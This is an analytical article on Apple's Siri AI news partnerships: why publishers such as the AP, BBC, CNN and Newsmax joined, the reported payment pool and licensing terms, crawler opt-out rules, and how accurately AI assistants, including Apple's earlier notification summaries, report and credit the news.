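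An iPhone set to French can also run Siri AI in Montreal, though Apple does not specify in its release whether this means Canadian or European French. The unqualified word "French" suggests that either will work, but Apple distinguishes between them for other features. It lists both for voicemail summaries and only the French of France for live translation of phone calls. Users in Montreal might therefore have to choose European French.

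The lack of a named French-language partner in Canada probably matters more than the variety of French. A bilingual user who prefers answers in English has to change the language of both Siri and the phone.

An iPhone in Dublin gets no partner reporting through Siri AI, whatever its model, software or language. A Mac there can run Siri AI if it has an M1 chip or later, macOS 27.2 and English as its language. Apple's Irish website advertises the assistant in English, including its ability to look things up online, and lists the iPhone, iPad and watch as exceptions.

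Apple did not exclude EU Macs from the news program, so partners' reporting should reach them. But Apple warns in the release that some features may be missing in some regions, and no partner has confirmed that its agreement covers the EU. The EU exception doesn't apply in Belfast, because Apple limits it to the 27 member states and Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom. Apple has not explained what happens when an iPhone crosses the Irish border. Its general guidance says that Apple Intelligence keeps working during travel, but does not address Siri AI in the EU.

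Siri AI has been available in Korean on iPhones in Seoul since 26 October, and one named partner, The Chosun Daily (Chosun Ilbo), publishes mainly in Korean. If Apple licensed the Korean edition and not only the English one, Siri AI could use the paper's daily reporting to answer questions about domestic politics. The paper is conservative, and Apple named no liberal Korean newspaper, such as the Hankyoreh. Any political balance would have to come from ordinary web pages, the BBC's Korean service or partners that Apple has not named.

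## Why outlets say they joined

At least five of the 21 named partners have publicly given reasons for joining: the Associated Press, the BBC, CNN, Newsmax and USA TODAY Co. Between them, they cite payment, control of their work, the accuracy of AI answers, and access to people who now get their news from AI. Four of the five mention accuracy or trust, and only the AP mentions payment.

The AP published its statement as a press release. The quotes from the BBC, CNN and USA TODAY Co. come from an AI-assisted Inquisitr article, so their exact wording is less certain. *Why Is Apple Paying News Publishers for Siri AI?* (Thesis9, 2026) gives the same reason for CNN, citing the entertainment trade publication Deadline. *Apple Puts Newsmax Inside Siri After Trump's FTC Warning* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Newsmax announced its agreement a day after Apple did.

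The Guardian, The Telegraph, RNZ and the three Canadian partners do not appear to have given reasons. The other ten, including The Washington Post and the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, may have done so in staff memos or investor calls, but Inquisitr quotes none of them.

### Payment and control

Kristin Heitmann, senior vice president and chief revenue officer of the Associated Press, called it crucial for technology companies and the news industry to create commercial models that "both protect intellectual property and provide fair compensation". The usual argument is that reporting costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy. If AI companies can use it for free, they profit from work that others funded, and publishers have less money for the reporting that future AI answers will depend on.

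The AP has a particular interest in being paid this way because it sells its stories to others and so depends less than a newspaper does on visits to its own website. Heitmann described technology companies as a growing group of customers. Thesis9, citing TechCrunch, lists an existing AP agreement with OpenAI and a reported one with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, signed in November 2026.

An unnamed CNN spokesperson explained to the press that the agreement fits a strategy that "ensures the safeguarding of its intellectual property". A contract can give a publisher control over its articles by allowing some uses and forbidding others. For example, it might let Apple retrieve articles but not train models on them, or limit how much of an article an answer may repeat. If Apple broke such a term, CNN could sue for breach of contract, which is usually simpler than a copyright case about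 AI. The spokesperson did not disclose what limits CNN had obtained, but said the network has several other AI partnerships and is discussing more.

Michael Reed, the chairman and chief executive of USA TODAY Co., said, "Apple values intellectual property and understands that accurate answers start with trusted journalism." Reed had been fighting unlicensed use of his company's work. In autumn 2025 he told investors that the company's sites had blocked 75 million AI bots in a single month, most of them from OpenAI. A publisher in that position sees a company that asks first and pays for articles very differently from one that takes them without permission.

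Apple's record is more mixed than Reed's praise suggests. The company leaves publishers to opt out of AI training instead of asking them first. In 2025, the novelists Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson sued Apple, alleging that it had trained AI models on pirated books.

Reed also cited the company's long relationship with Apple, which covers the App Store, Apple Podcasts, Apple News and Apple News+. No other partner has publicly given this reason. It is somewhat persuasive, because a publisher that has dealt with Apple for years knows how it pays and treats suppliers, which makes a new agreement with uncertain returns less risky. But other publishers had similar experience with Apple News+ and left.

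Payment was probably a bigger reason than the five statements suggest. Publishers did not need a contract to appear in Siri AI's answers or to refuse to let their work be used for training, but Apple had no obligation to pay them without one. The agreements may also give partners something Apple has not disclosed, such as better placement in answers.

### Accuracy and reach

Heitmann made an argument about accuracy similar to Reed's, saying that "accurate answers start with factual, nonpartisan and independent reporting". A language model can't attend a trial or phone a witness, so its answers about yesterday's events depend on someone who did. If that person's account is wrong, the answer will probably be wrong too.

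The argument is strongest for local news, because a single reporter's story may be the only reliable account of a school board meeting, while dozens of outlets cover a presidential speech. Of the five partners, only USA TODAY Co. gave local coverage as a reason, and that reason isn't specific to Apple. When the company licensed new and archived articles to Meta in December 2025, Reed also described that deal as proof of the value of its local and national content.

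For the BBC, Peter Archer, its programme director for generative AI in 2025, wrote that "trusted, impartial journalism has never been more important". The BBC has seen how an inaccurate AI product can harm its reputation. Tom's Guide's *Apple’s Siri news fix has a big Gen Z problem* recounts how an Apple Intelligence summary of news alerts made it appear that the BBC had reported that the murder suspect Luigi Mangione had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC had not reported that he had. Apple suspended these summaries in early 2025, and MacRumors reports that they stayed off for more than a year.

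That case also shows a limit of the accuracy argument. Apple's software garbled correct BBC reporting, so good sources alone do not guarantee a good answer. A contract might at least give the BBC a way to demand corrections, though it has not said that it has one.

Archer's other reason was to reach people who "increasingly turn to AI-powered services" to find out what is happening. This reason is more persuasive from the BBC than from most publishers, because the BBC has a duty to serve the households that pay its licence fee, wherever they look for news. It also shows no advertising on its website in Britain, so it loses less money there when someone reads an answer and doesn't visit. There is still some risk that people who don't notice an answer came from the BBC may become less willing to pay the fee.

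The BBC cares about both money and control, though Archer mentions neither in the quoted remarks. In 2025 it threatened to sue Perplexity, an AI search company, for reproducing its articles, and demanded compensation.

Newsmax's chief executive, Christopher Ruddy, also began from the growing use of AI for news, but concluded that AI platforms should offer "a broad diversity of credible news sources and perspectives", in a statement quoted in *Apple AI will promote far-right propaganda* (Crosby and Sims, 2026). The best argument for this is that an assistant gives each user one answer, while a search engine gives a page of links to choose from. If the assistant draws only on outlets with similar views, users may never learn that others see the matter differently.

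No other partner has publicly given diversity of perspectives as a reason, and that reason is in some tension with the AP's statement. Heitmann wants answers to be based on nonpartisan reporting, while Ruddy wants them to include a range of viewpoints. An assistant could do both if it presented opinions as opinions and kept them separate from questions of fact, such as who won an election.

The five statements compare as follows:

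| Partner | Payment | Control | Reach | Accuracy or trust | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | Fair compensation | Protection of intellectual property | News on more platforms | Factual, nonpartisan reporting | |
| BBC | | | People turning to AI for news | Trusted, impartial journalism | |
| CNN | | Safeguarding of intellectual property | | | |
| Newsmax | | | People turning to AI for news | Credible sources | Diversity of perspectives |
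| USA TODAY Co. | | Apple's respect for intellectual property | | Trusted journalism | Local coverage, long relationship with Apple |

Some of the publishers' statements share wording. The AP and USA TODAY Co. both use the phrase "accurate answers start with", and the BBC and Newsmax both write of people who turn to AI "to discover and understand" the news. These may be stock publicity phrases, or Apple may have suggested wording to its partners or asked to approve theirs, since companies often agree on language before they announce a deal. If Apple did, the statements are weaker evidence of why each publisher signed.

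Apple presents Siri AI's links as a way for users to explore a topic on the publisher's own platform, but none of the quoted remarks mentions gaining visitors from the links.

### The case against joining

The main arguments against such agreements predate Apple's program. Jessica Lessin, the founder of the technology news site The Information, made them in 2024 in *Media Companies Are Making a Huge Mistake With AI*. She argued that publishers had repeatedly reshaped their businesses to suit technology companies in return for money and audiences, and that this had never worked out as they hoped. In her view, AI companies undervalue journalism while building products meant to replace it, and publishers should be patient rather than license their work for relatively little.

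The Atlantic, which is now an Apple partner, published Lessin's essay and within days announced a licensing deal with OpenAI. Damon Beres, an editor at the magazine, then criticized the deal in *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI*, and the staff union objected to how little management had disclosed about it.

Part of the objection is that publishers could lose visits. A publisher earns money from visitors through advertisements and subscriptions, and some visitors may become regular readers. Someone who is satisfied with Siri AI's answer has no need to visit, so the publisher gains only if Apple pays more than the lost visit was worth. Voorhees, a small publisher, fears this loss. Thesis9 adds that payment by use, which Apple reportedly plans, could favor large general-news brands over specialist titles.

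Critics also worry about the price. Publishers negotiate with Apple one at a time and don't know what the others have been offered. A publisher that badly needs cash may accept a low fee, which AI companies can then treat as the going rate. Apple can do without almost any single publisher, while a struggling newspaper may find it hard to refuse new income.

A publisher gains little by refusing alone, which is the best argument for joining. Copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it. If the Los Angeles Times withheld its report of an earthquake, Siri AI could answer from another outlet's report, and the newspaper would lose the visit and the fee. Publishers might get better terms if they all refused together, but each has a reason to sign before the others do. The argument is weaker for exclusive reporting, such as a long investigation, because Siri AI has no substitute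 until other outlets pick up the story.

### The objection to Newsmax

Other critics object to Apple's choice of partners. Darcy (2026), in *Apple's Rotten Source*, reported that Newsmax's inclusion had outraged news executives, one of whom called Apple "rotten to the core". He also reported criticism from a former Apple executive. It is unclear whether any of the news executives work for Apple's other partners.

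Crosby and Sims make the fullest case. They note that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets, gave Newsmax 20 out of 100, and that Wikipedia's editors discourage citing it. They also write that in October 2026 a Newsmax host blamed a Covid vaccine for blood clots in the lungs of the football player Jalen Hurts. Newsmax also settled with a second voting-machine company, Smartmatic, over its coverage of the 2020 election. According to Shalev, the two settlements total $107 million.

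Crosby and Sims also point to a rule for Apple News, Apple's separate news app, which Apple says is "not intended" for outlets that publish factual inaccuracies or fail to follow accepted journalistic standards. They argue that Newsmax clearly fails this test and that Apple signed it for Siri AI anyway. The rule does not cover Siri AI, but Apple could have applied the same standard there.

Both Crosby and Sims and Shalev connect the choice to political pressure. In February 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, wrote to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. He warned that technology companies may break the law if they suppress or promote articles in news feeds because of the articles' political viewpoint. The letter gave Apple a motive to include a conservative outlet, but it doesn't prove that Apple did so for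 this reason, since it concerned news aggregators and feeds.

This objection makes the other publishers' statements about accuracy harder to apply to the whole program, though it does not show that they were wrong to join. The AP can vouch for its own reporting, but it has no evident say over what else Siri AI uses in the same answer.

### Suing one AI company and licensing to another

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in New York. It alleged that they had copied millions of its articles to build AI models, and that ChatGPT could reproduce some of them almost word for word. The newspaper said in its complaint that it had first spent months trying to reach an agreement with both companies. OpenAI argues that training on published material is fair use, which US copyright law allows without permission. In 2025 the judge let the main claims go ahead.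 The case, since combined with suits by authors and other news publishers, was still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for writers.

Neither Inquisitr nor Thesis9 reports that the Times gave a reason for its absence from Apple's list. When the newspaper left Apple News in 2020, it said the app gave it little direct relationship with readers and little control over the business. Those complaints were about a different product and may not apply to Siri AI.

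The Times has explained how it can sue one AI company and license its work to another. When it signed with Amazon in 2025, its chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, told staff that the deal followed from the principle that good journalism is worth paying for. She described commercial deals and legal enforcement as two ways to have the newspaper's work properly valued.

All three of Apple's named Canadian partners have been involved in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The Globe and Mail, Postmedia and the Toronto Star's parent, Torstar, sued in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in November 2024, along with The Canadian Press and CBC/Radio-Canada, neither of which Apple named. The publishers alleged that OpenAI had copied their articles without permission, bypassed technical barriers and broken their websites' terms of use. They asked for damages of up to C$20,000 per article and an order for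 OpenAI to stop. OpenAI said that its use of public material was lawful and that publishers could easily opt out.

OpenAI also argued that the case belonged in the United States. In November 2025 the Ontario court ruled that it could hear the claim, but did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Signing with Apple is consistent with that lawsuit. In a joint statement when they sued, the Canadian publishers welcomed new technology but insisted that any use of their intellectual property "must be on fair terms". They objected to AI companies using their journalism without permission or payment, and a contract with Apple presumably provides both.

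Condé Nast and The Atlantic, also partners in Apple's program, licensed their work to OpenAI in 2024 and sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, in February 2025. Their co-plaintiffs were The Guardian, the Los Angeles Times, the Toronto Star and several publishers outside Apple's program.

Licences may help publishers in American courts. A judge deciding whether a use is fair considers its effect on the market for the work, and a series of paid agreements is evidence that such a market exists. Judges have disagreed, though, about whether lost fees for AI training count as harm. The argument is weaker in Canada, because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the availability of a licence is not relevant to whether a use is fair.

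It is less clear whether the publishers treat Apple and OpenAI alike over any past use of their articles. Apple may have trained models on some of the Canadian publishers' articles before it paid for any. Those publishers have not said whether they believe it did, or whether their agreements with Apple settle claims over past use.

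## What publishers are paid and what rights they grant

The partners' statements about fair payment and control are hard to check, because the only confirmed fact about the terms is Apple's statement that the agreements are commercial. Apple did not answer Scire's request for comment. Most other information about the terms comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal in August, while Apple was still negotiating, and to The Information at the end of November, after Apple had signed the agreements.

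### Tracing the reported sums

In a Journal report on 12 August, Alexandra Bruell's sources described multi-year agreements under which Apple would pay publishers when it used their content. Mendes, in *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access*, quotes the report's statement that Apple had discussed "a possible nine-figure budget for the payments", which the report attributed to the sources. Nine figures means at least $100 million and less than $1 billion. The quoted passage doesn't specify a period, so the budget could have been for one year or for the full length of the agreements. The sources were also describing a proposal, which Apple may have changed before anyone signed.

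The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool to Improve its Siri AI* cites two people familiar with the signed agreements, who said that Apple pays publishers according to how much it uses their content, "out of a pool of money Apple has set aside". Payment by use is the best-supported of the unconfirmed terms, because the Journal's sources had also described it three months earlier.

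The evidence for the $100 million figure is weaker. According to Thesis9, Macworld described a fixed pool of $100 million and credited The Information, while India Today credited the Journal's August report with a figure of at least $100 million and possibly far more. India Today's version adds nothing to "nine-figure", because $100 million is the smallest nine-figure sum. PhoneArena made the same conversion in August, writing of a "$100+ million deal" and then of hundreds of millions. Macworld's figure may be new information about the signed agreements, or it may be the August number applied to the November pool.

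| Claim | Original report | What it describes | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year agreements | The Wall Street Journal, August | Proposal | Length unknown |
| Payment when Apple uses content | The Wall Street Journal, August; The Information, November | Proposal; signed agreements | |
| Possible nine-figure budget | The Wall Street Journal, August | Proposal | Unclear |
| Pool of money divided by use | The Information, November | Signed agreements | Unclear |
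| $100 million | The Information, according to Macworld | Apparently the signed agreements | Unclear |

If Apple pays $100 million a year, an equal split among the 21 named partners would give each about $4.8 million a year. If the $100 million covers three years, each would get about $1.6 million a year. The real split will not be equal, and the partners Apple did not name would also take a share.

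### How a pool divides the money

In a pool of this kind, each publisher's share of the money equals its share of all uses of partners' articles. The numbers in the following example are invented, except for the $100 million pool. If Siri AI uses partners' articles a billion times in a year, and 20 million of those uses, or 2%, are of one newspaper's articles, that newspaper receives $2 million, or 10 cents per use.

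The next year, Siri AI becomes more popular and uses partners' articles two billion times, but it still uses the newspaper's articles 20 million times. The newspaper's share falls to 1%, and its payment halves to $1 million.

The table compares this with a fixed fee of $2 million and a fixed price of 10 cents per use, and adds two more invented cases.

| Case | Newspaper's uses | All partners' uses | Paid from pool | Fixed fee | 10 cents per use |
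|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 million | 1 billion | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total doubles, newspaper's uses stay level | 20 million | 2 billion | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Newspaper's uses halve, total stays level | 10 million | 1 billion | $1 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Both double | 40 million | 2 billion | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |

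Under a fixed fee, Apple risks paying for articles it hardly uses. The newspaper gains nothing from heavy use, but it can plan its budget. Under a fixed price per use, the newspaper's income depends on how often Apple uses that newspaper's articles, while Apple bears the risk that total use grows. In the two cases where total use doubles, Apple's bill for all partners rises from $100 million to $200 million.

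With a pool, Apple pays $100 million in every row. The newspaper bears the risk that Siri AI will use it less or use other partners more. Its payment rises if Siri AI uses the others less, but the newspaper controls neither their reporting nor the software that chooses among the partners.

Adding partners has the effect shown in the second row. Apple has promised more publishers, and each newcomer would reduce the existing partners' payments unless Apple added money or Siri AI used the newcomer's pages in place of pages from outside the program. Siri AI is also spreading to more devices. MacRumors reports that an update on 13 November brought it to Apple TV 4K boxes, although Apple's November release does not list their operating system. If use of every partner's pages grew at the same rate, no partner's payment would fall, but each use would earn less.

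A fixed pool benefits partners in one way, because it gives Apple no financial reason to steer answers away from the publishers it pays. Apple's costs stay the same whichever sources Siri AI uses. Under a price per use, Apple would save money whenever Siri AI answered from an ordinary web page instead of a partner's article.

The example assumes that Apple pays out the whole pool. The Information's wording and the Journal's account of a budget also fit a price per use with a cap on total spending. In that case, Apple would keep any unspent money in a year of low use, and partners would receive less than the example suggests.

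The term "revenue pool" could also mislead, because it suggests a share of Apple's income. The Information describes money that Apple has set aside, and does not tie the amount to Apple's earnings from Siri AI. Apple News+, by contrast, reportedly divides half of its subscription money among publishers according to how long people spend reading their articles, so the sum grows as subscribers join.

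### What counts as a use

Apple has not disclosed how it counts uses. It could count every article the search finds, every article the model receives, every link in an answer, or every link a user taps. These methods would produce very different totals. A local paper whose story supplies one fact in a long answer might get full credit under one method and nothing under another.

Articles republished on other sites make the count harder. On the day of the announcement, Scire asked Siri AI for the day's top news, and one of the two links in the answer led to a USA TODAY Co. article on Yahoo News. Yahoo is not a named partner, so if Apple counts by website, USA TODAY Co. might earn nothing from that answer. The AP has much more at stake, since its customers all over the world publish its stories on their own sites. No partner has disclosed whether its contract covers such copies.

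The Next Web's *Apple wants to pay publishers per use, not per year* points out that publishers can audit payment by use only if they can see the count. Apple's search notice permits it to share aggregated figures with publishers, which would help a partner track its own use over time. But the partner would also need the total for all other publishers to check its payment from a pool, and Apple may regard that total as confidential.

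A count of uses also doesn't reflect what an article cost to produce. A football score and the result of a year-long investigation might each count once, and people probably ask for scores more often. This suits publishers that produce a lot of quick, factual news better than it suits a magazine like The Atlantic, unless Apple gives some uses more weight than others.

### Leaving the program and refusing training

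Thesis9 attributes two further terms to India Today: partners can leave if the agreement does not work for them financially, and they can stop Apple from training models on their stories while still appearing in Siri AI's answers. Thesis9 could not confirm either term with Apple or the publishers. It is unclear where India Today got the terms. If they came from the August reporting, they describe the proposal.

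A right to leave would matter more in this program than under a fixed fee, because a publisher with no guaranteed minimum can't know in advance what a multi-year agreement is worth. Leaving would limit the publisher's losses if payments turned out small. How much it would limit them depends on the notice period and on whether Apple must delete any archive the publisher had supplied.

A publisher that left the program might lose the payment and still appear in Siri AI's answers, because Apple could still crawl its open pages and use them, as it does with other websites. To disappear from the answers, the publisher would also have to add the "nosnippet" tag to its pages.

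Apple already lets every website refuse to have its content used for training, so the reported right to refuse is less of a concession than it sounds. A contract could still add protection, because the public rule applies to pages the crawler collects and might not cover subscriber-only articles or archives that a publisher delivered directly.

India Today's wording also implies that Apple may train on a partner's articles unless the partner objects. Engadget, citing the Journal, says Apple secured AI training rights in earlier agreements with publishers. In 2023, Apple offered publishers multi-year deals worth at least $50 million to license their news archives, according to a New York Times report relayed by MacRumors.

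The Next Web argues that Apple is buying something different this time, because using articles to answer questions about the day's news is separate from training on old ones. This fits the August proposal, which covered current news, but the November program also includes past reporting.

### Apple's crawler rules and publishers without a contract

Without signing anything, a publisher can already use Applebot-Extended to keep its content out of training and nosnippet to keep it out of AI answers. It can also block Apple's crawler, Applebot. PPC Land explains that none of these instructions overrides the others.

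| Publisher's instruction | Apple's search results | AI answers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full entry | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refuse Applebot-Extended | Full entry | Allowed | Refused |
| Add nosnippet | Title only | Refused | Allowed |
| Both of these | Title only | Refused | Refused |
| Refuse Applebot | No new crawling | No new crawling | No new crawling |

A publisher that uses both Applebot-Extended and nosnippet is almost fully protected from Apple's AI and can still be found in Apple's search results, though with a poorer entry.

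The nosnippet tag applies to a whole page, so a newspaper cannot offer Siri AI the first two paragraphs of a story and withhold the rest. In a later summary of the rules, PPC Land says Applebot-Extended governs the training of Apple's "general purpose foundation models". That phrase may exclude more specialised models, such as one that ranks search results.

If a publisher does nothing, Apple may use its pages both for answers and to help train models, and has announced no payment for either. Most news sites in the world are in this position. Scire's launch-day answers included links to The Profiler, a South African news site, and to a roundup from DailyAI, neither of which is a named partner. Some of the sites Apple uses could be partners it did not name, but it is unlikely that all of the sites are under contract.

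Apple pays some publishers to use their work in a way that it uses other publishers' work for free, which complicates the claim that the program pays for journalism. Some partners may be supplying subscriber-only articles, which Apple's crawler skips. But for a free site such as RNZ's, much of what Apple pays for is probably permission and a lower risk of a lawsuit.

Technical barriers might give publishers without a contract more bargaining power. The Next Web reported in August that Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects many websites, had set a September deadline after which it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid. It is unclear whether the policy covers Applebot, because Apple also uses it for ordinary search. A publisher that blocks Applebot also gives up its place in Apple's search results.

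### Partners' agreements with other AI companies

Many of Apple's partners have already licensed their work to its competitors. Thesis9, citing TechCrunch, lists agreements between OpenAI and the AP, The Atlantic and Axios, between Google and CNN and The Guardian, and between Meta and CNN and USA TODAY. The public terms of some of these agreements are as follows, though the companies may have renegotiated the older ones since:

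| Apple partner | AI company | Start | Public or reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | OpenAI | 2023 | Licence to part of the AP's text archive |
| AP | Google | 2025 | Live news feed for the Gemini chatbot |
| AP | Anthropic | 2026 | Reportedly Anthropic's first agreement of this kind |
| CNN | Meta | 2025 | Current news in Meta's assistant, with links |
| Condé Nast | OpenAI | 2024 | Multi-year; articles in ChatGPT |
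| Condé Nast | Amazon | 2025 | Articles in Rufus, a shopping assistant |
| The Guardian | OpenAI | 2025 | Reporting in ChatGPT, with attribution |
| People Inc. | OpenAI | 2024 | Fixed fee plus a variable part |
| People Inc. | Microsoft | 2025 | Payment by use in the assistant Copilot |

Only a few sums are public. People Inc. receives at least $16 million a year from OpenAI, according to press estimates based on its owner's accounts. The Next Web reports that Amazon pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, and that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the Journal's owner, is potentially worth more than $250 million over five years. Neither publisher is on Apple's list. The Next Web calls both figures minimums, but "potentially" suggests that the News Corp figure was an upper estimate, and part of it was reportedly credits for using OpenAI's products.

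Even if Apple pays out a $100 million pool every year, People Inc. would need to account for 16% of all partners' uses to match its estimated income from OpenAI, and The New York Times, if it joined, would need 20% to 25% to match its fee from Amazon. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Apple, because Amazon's agreement with the Times includes training and Apple's agreements may not. The required shares would be far lower if the pool is closer to the top of the nine-figure range.

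Payment by use is also less new than some of the August coverage implied. PYMNTS's *Apple Discusses Paying Publishers to Improve Siri* suggests that Apple could establish a different model of paying for news. Large AI companies had usually guaranteed a fee, as the Journal reported, but Microsoft's agreement with People Inc. already tied payment to use. In 2025 Perplexity, the AI search company, set aside $42.5 million to divide among publishers according to use. CNN, Condé Nast, the Los Angeles Times and The Washington Post joined that scheme, so they had some experience of a pool before they signed with Apple.

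None of the reports describes Apple's agreements as exclusive. A publisher that already receives a guaranteed fee from another AI company can treat Apple's payments as extra income and accept that they will vary. A newspaper without one is in a weaker position, because it cannot safely rely on Apple's payments to hire a reporter when they may halve if other partners' articles become more popular.

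## Whether the answers credit partners and get the news right

Partners hope Siri AI will bring them new readers and report their work accurately. Only one small test of its news answers is public. The other evidence comes from rival AI products and an earlier Apple feature that garbled the news.

### The launch-day test

Apple promised on 30 November that answers include links to the sources used to write them, so that users can read more "directly on the publisher's platform". The same day, Sarah Scire, deputy editor of Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, asked Siri AI for Monday's news, the weekend's news and news around Boston. Scire reported these results:

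| Question | Subjects named in the report | Links | Where the links led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's news | End of the hurricane season, an Amazon conference, failed coalition talks in Israel, Nvidia export controls, a visit to China by Kim Jong Un | 2 | A USA TODAY Co. article on Yahoo News, a roundup from DailyAI |
| The weekend's news | Seizure of United Fidelity Bank, Iranian threats to US data centers, Spain's political shift to the right | 2 | The Profiler, a South African news site, and a company's press release |
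| News around Boston | None | 3 | Homepages of The Boston Globe and the local CBS and NBC stations |

All three answers had links, but none of the seven led to a named partner's own website. The only partner article among them opened on Yahoo News.

The weekend answer had the worst links. Siri AI gave no source for any of its top three stories, and its two links were about South Africa's presidency of a United Nations conference and an index of supply chain activity. Siri AI must have looked up news as recent as the bank seizure, so it presumably used pages that it did not link to, which is hard to reconcile with Apple's promise.

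The two links in Monday's answer could have supported part of it. The Yahoo page was a live blog of Florida news, which may well have covered the end of the hurricane season, and an AI newsletter might mention Nvidia or Amazon. Neither is an obvious source for the talks in Israel. GeekRadar's *Apple signs news publishers for Siri AI* (2026) warns against judging an answer by its number of links, since one article can support several facts. Readers need to be able to match each fact to the passage that supports it.

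The Boston links did open publishers' own homepages, but these change all day. Someone who follows a link that evening may find a different lead story and have to guess which headline Siri AI was describing. GeekRadar adds that news agencies update their stories, so two versions of one article can give different numbers. A link to the article lets the reader check its timestamp and any correction.

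Scire thought Siri AI had answered "reasonably well", but did not report checking each statement. The South African page suggests that Siri AI was using recent material. The page was a bulletin for 6 p.m. local time (11 a.m. in Boston), and Scire's article appeared at 2:36 that afternoon. This supports Apple's claim of timeliness, but it doesn't show that the partnerships helped, because The Profiler is not a named partner.

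Three questions are enough to show that Siri AI does not always link to its sources, but too few to show how often it fails to. Even if half of its news answers linked to a partner's own site, a tester who asked three questions would see no such link one time in eight. Asking for a roundup may also produce worse links than asking about a single event. The title of *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report on chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, suggests that the same question can get a different answer the next day.

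Scire did not name the device or the software version, and Apple requires version 27.2 or later. Some partners' reporting may also not have been available yet, although the Associated Press had announced that its reporting was.

No later independent test appears to have been published by 5 December. iMore's *Siri AI’s news partnerships include AP and BBC* (2026) welcomed the agreements but noted the lack of comparative accuracy results. Outsiders cannot easily produce such results because only Apple can switch off the partners' articles.

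### How often people follow the links

Apple has published no figures on how often people tap the links in Siri AI's answers. The best measurements are for Google, which shows an AI summary above the ordinary results of some searches. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, who made nearly 69,000 Google searches. About 18% of those searches produced an AI summary.

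When a summary appeared, people clicked a link inside it on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits without a summary. Google called the study's method flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative.

The summaries may not account for the entire gap between 8% and 15%. Google showed them more often for long, specific questions, and people who ask those may be less interested in visiting a website anyway. The 1% figure does not depend on that comparison.

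Surveys suggest more clicking than Pew's 1%. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites a finding that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The two figures are compatible because the survey counts people and Pew counted visits. Someone who follows one link in fifty can truthfully say they click on links. People also tend to misjudge their own habits, so Pew's measured figure is the better guide to traffic.

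Siri AI's click rate could be higher or lower than Google's. Google's summaries sit above a page of other links, while the links in a Siri AI answer may be the only ones on the screen, which could encourage people to use them. But many people talk to Siri while driving or cooking, and someone who only hears an answer has no link to tap. Pew's data also cover every kind of search, and people might be more likely to want details about a new tax than about a football score.

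Even a click rate several times Pew's would bring modest traffic. If a newspaper's links appeared in 20 million answers a year and people tapped a link in 1% of those answers, it would gain 200,000 visits, or about 550 a day. That is small for a national newspaper, so the reported usage-based payments may matter more to such partners than the traffic.

Readers who never tap a link may still notice a publisher's name, which helps a broadcaster like the BBC that wants the public to know what it does. How much it helps depends on whether Siri AI names its sources in the text, or aloud when it speaks, and Apple has promised only links.

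### The false headlines of 2024 and 2025

Apple has already had one public failure with AI and the news. In late 2024 it introduced notification summaries, an Apple Intelligence feature that condensed several alerts from one app into a line or two. The summary appeared under the app's icon, so mistakes by Apple's software looked like the publisher's.

In November 2024, a summary of New York Times alerts stated that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested. The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest. In December, a summary under the BBC's name falsely stated that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. In January 2025, another summary of BBC alerts named Luke Littler world darts champion hours before the final began, when he had won only his semi-final. The same month, a summary stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal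 had come out as gay, but the BBC's story was about a Brazilian player.

The BBC complained to Apple in December. After the January errors, the BBC said it was "essential that Apple fixes this problem urgently" because it had happened several times. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, asked Apple to remove the feature.

Apple first promised a clearer label to show when its software had written the text. The label would have shown readers that any errors were Apple's, but it would not have made the summaries more accurate. Apple then turned the summaries off for news and entertainment apps in iOS 18.3, released on 27 January 2025.

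Apple brought the summaries back as an option in iOS 26, released in September 2025, with a warning that summarizing can change a headline's meaning. Going by that date, they were off for about eight months, although MacRumors (2026) says more than a year.

In every case, the software introduced the error when it shortened a correct alert. It reported a warrant as an arrest and a semi-final win as a title.

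Siri AI may be less prone to this kind of error. The notification summaries came from a small model running on the phone, which was given only a few short alerts, while Siri AI can use much larger models on servers and can probably process longer passages. But its task is harder, because a notification summary combines alerts from a single outlet, while an answer about the day's news may combine several outlets' reports, which may disagree or have been written hours apart.

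### How other AI assistants handle the news

The BBC's most recent joint study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). For the study, which predates Siri AI, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity.

Journalists from the broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers. They checked whether the facts were right, whether the sources supported them, whether the assistant separated opinion from fact, and whether it gave enough context. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had a problem of some kind. The journalists found major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20% of answers.

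Sourcing was a bigger problem than accuracy. The journalists found serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of answers. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

The Gemini result probably isn't much of a guide to Siri AI, even though Apple developed its models in collaboration with Google. Sourcing depends heavily on the search system and on how the product attaches links, and Apple uses its own search service. The broadcasters also collected the answers in May and June 2025, well before Apple built its current models.

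The answers were already showing signs of improvement. In a BBC study published in February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems. The comparable figure in the later EBU study was 37%.

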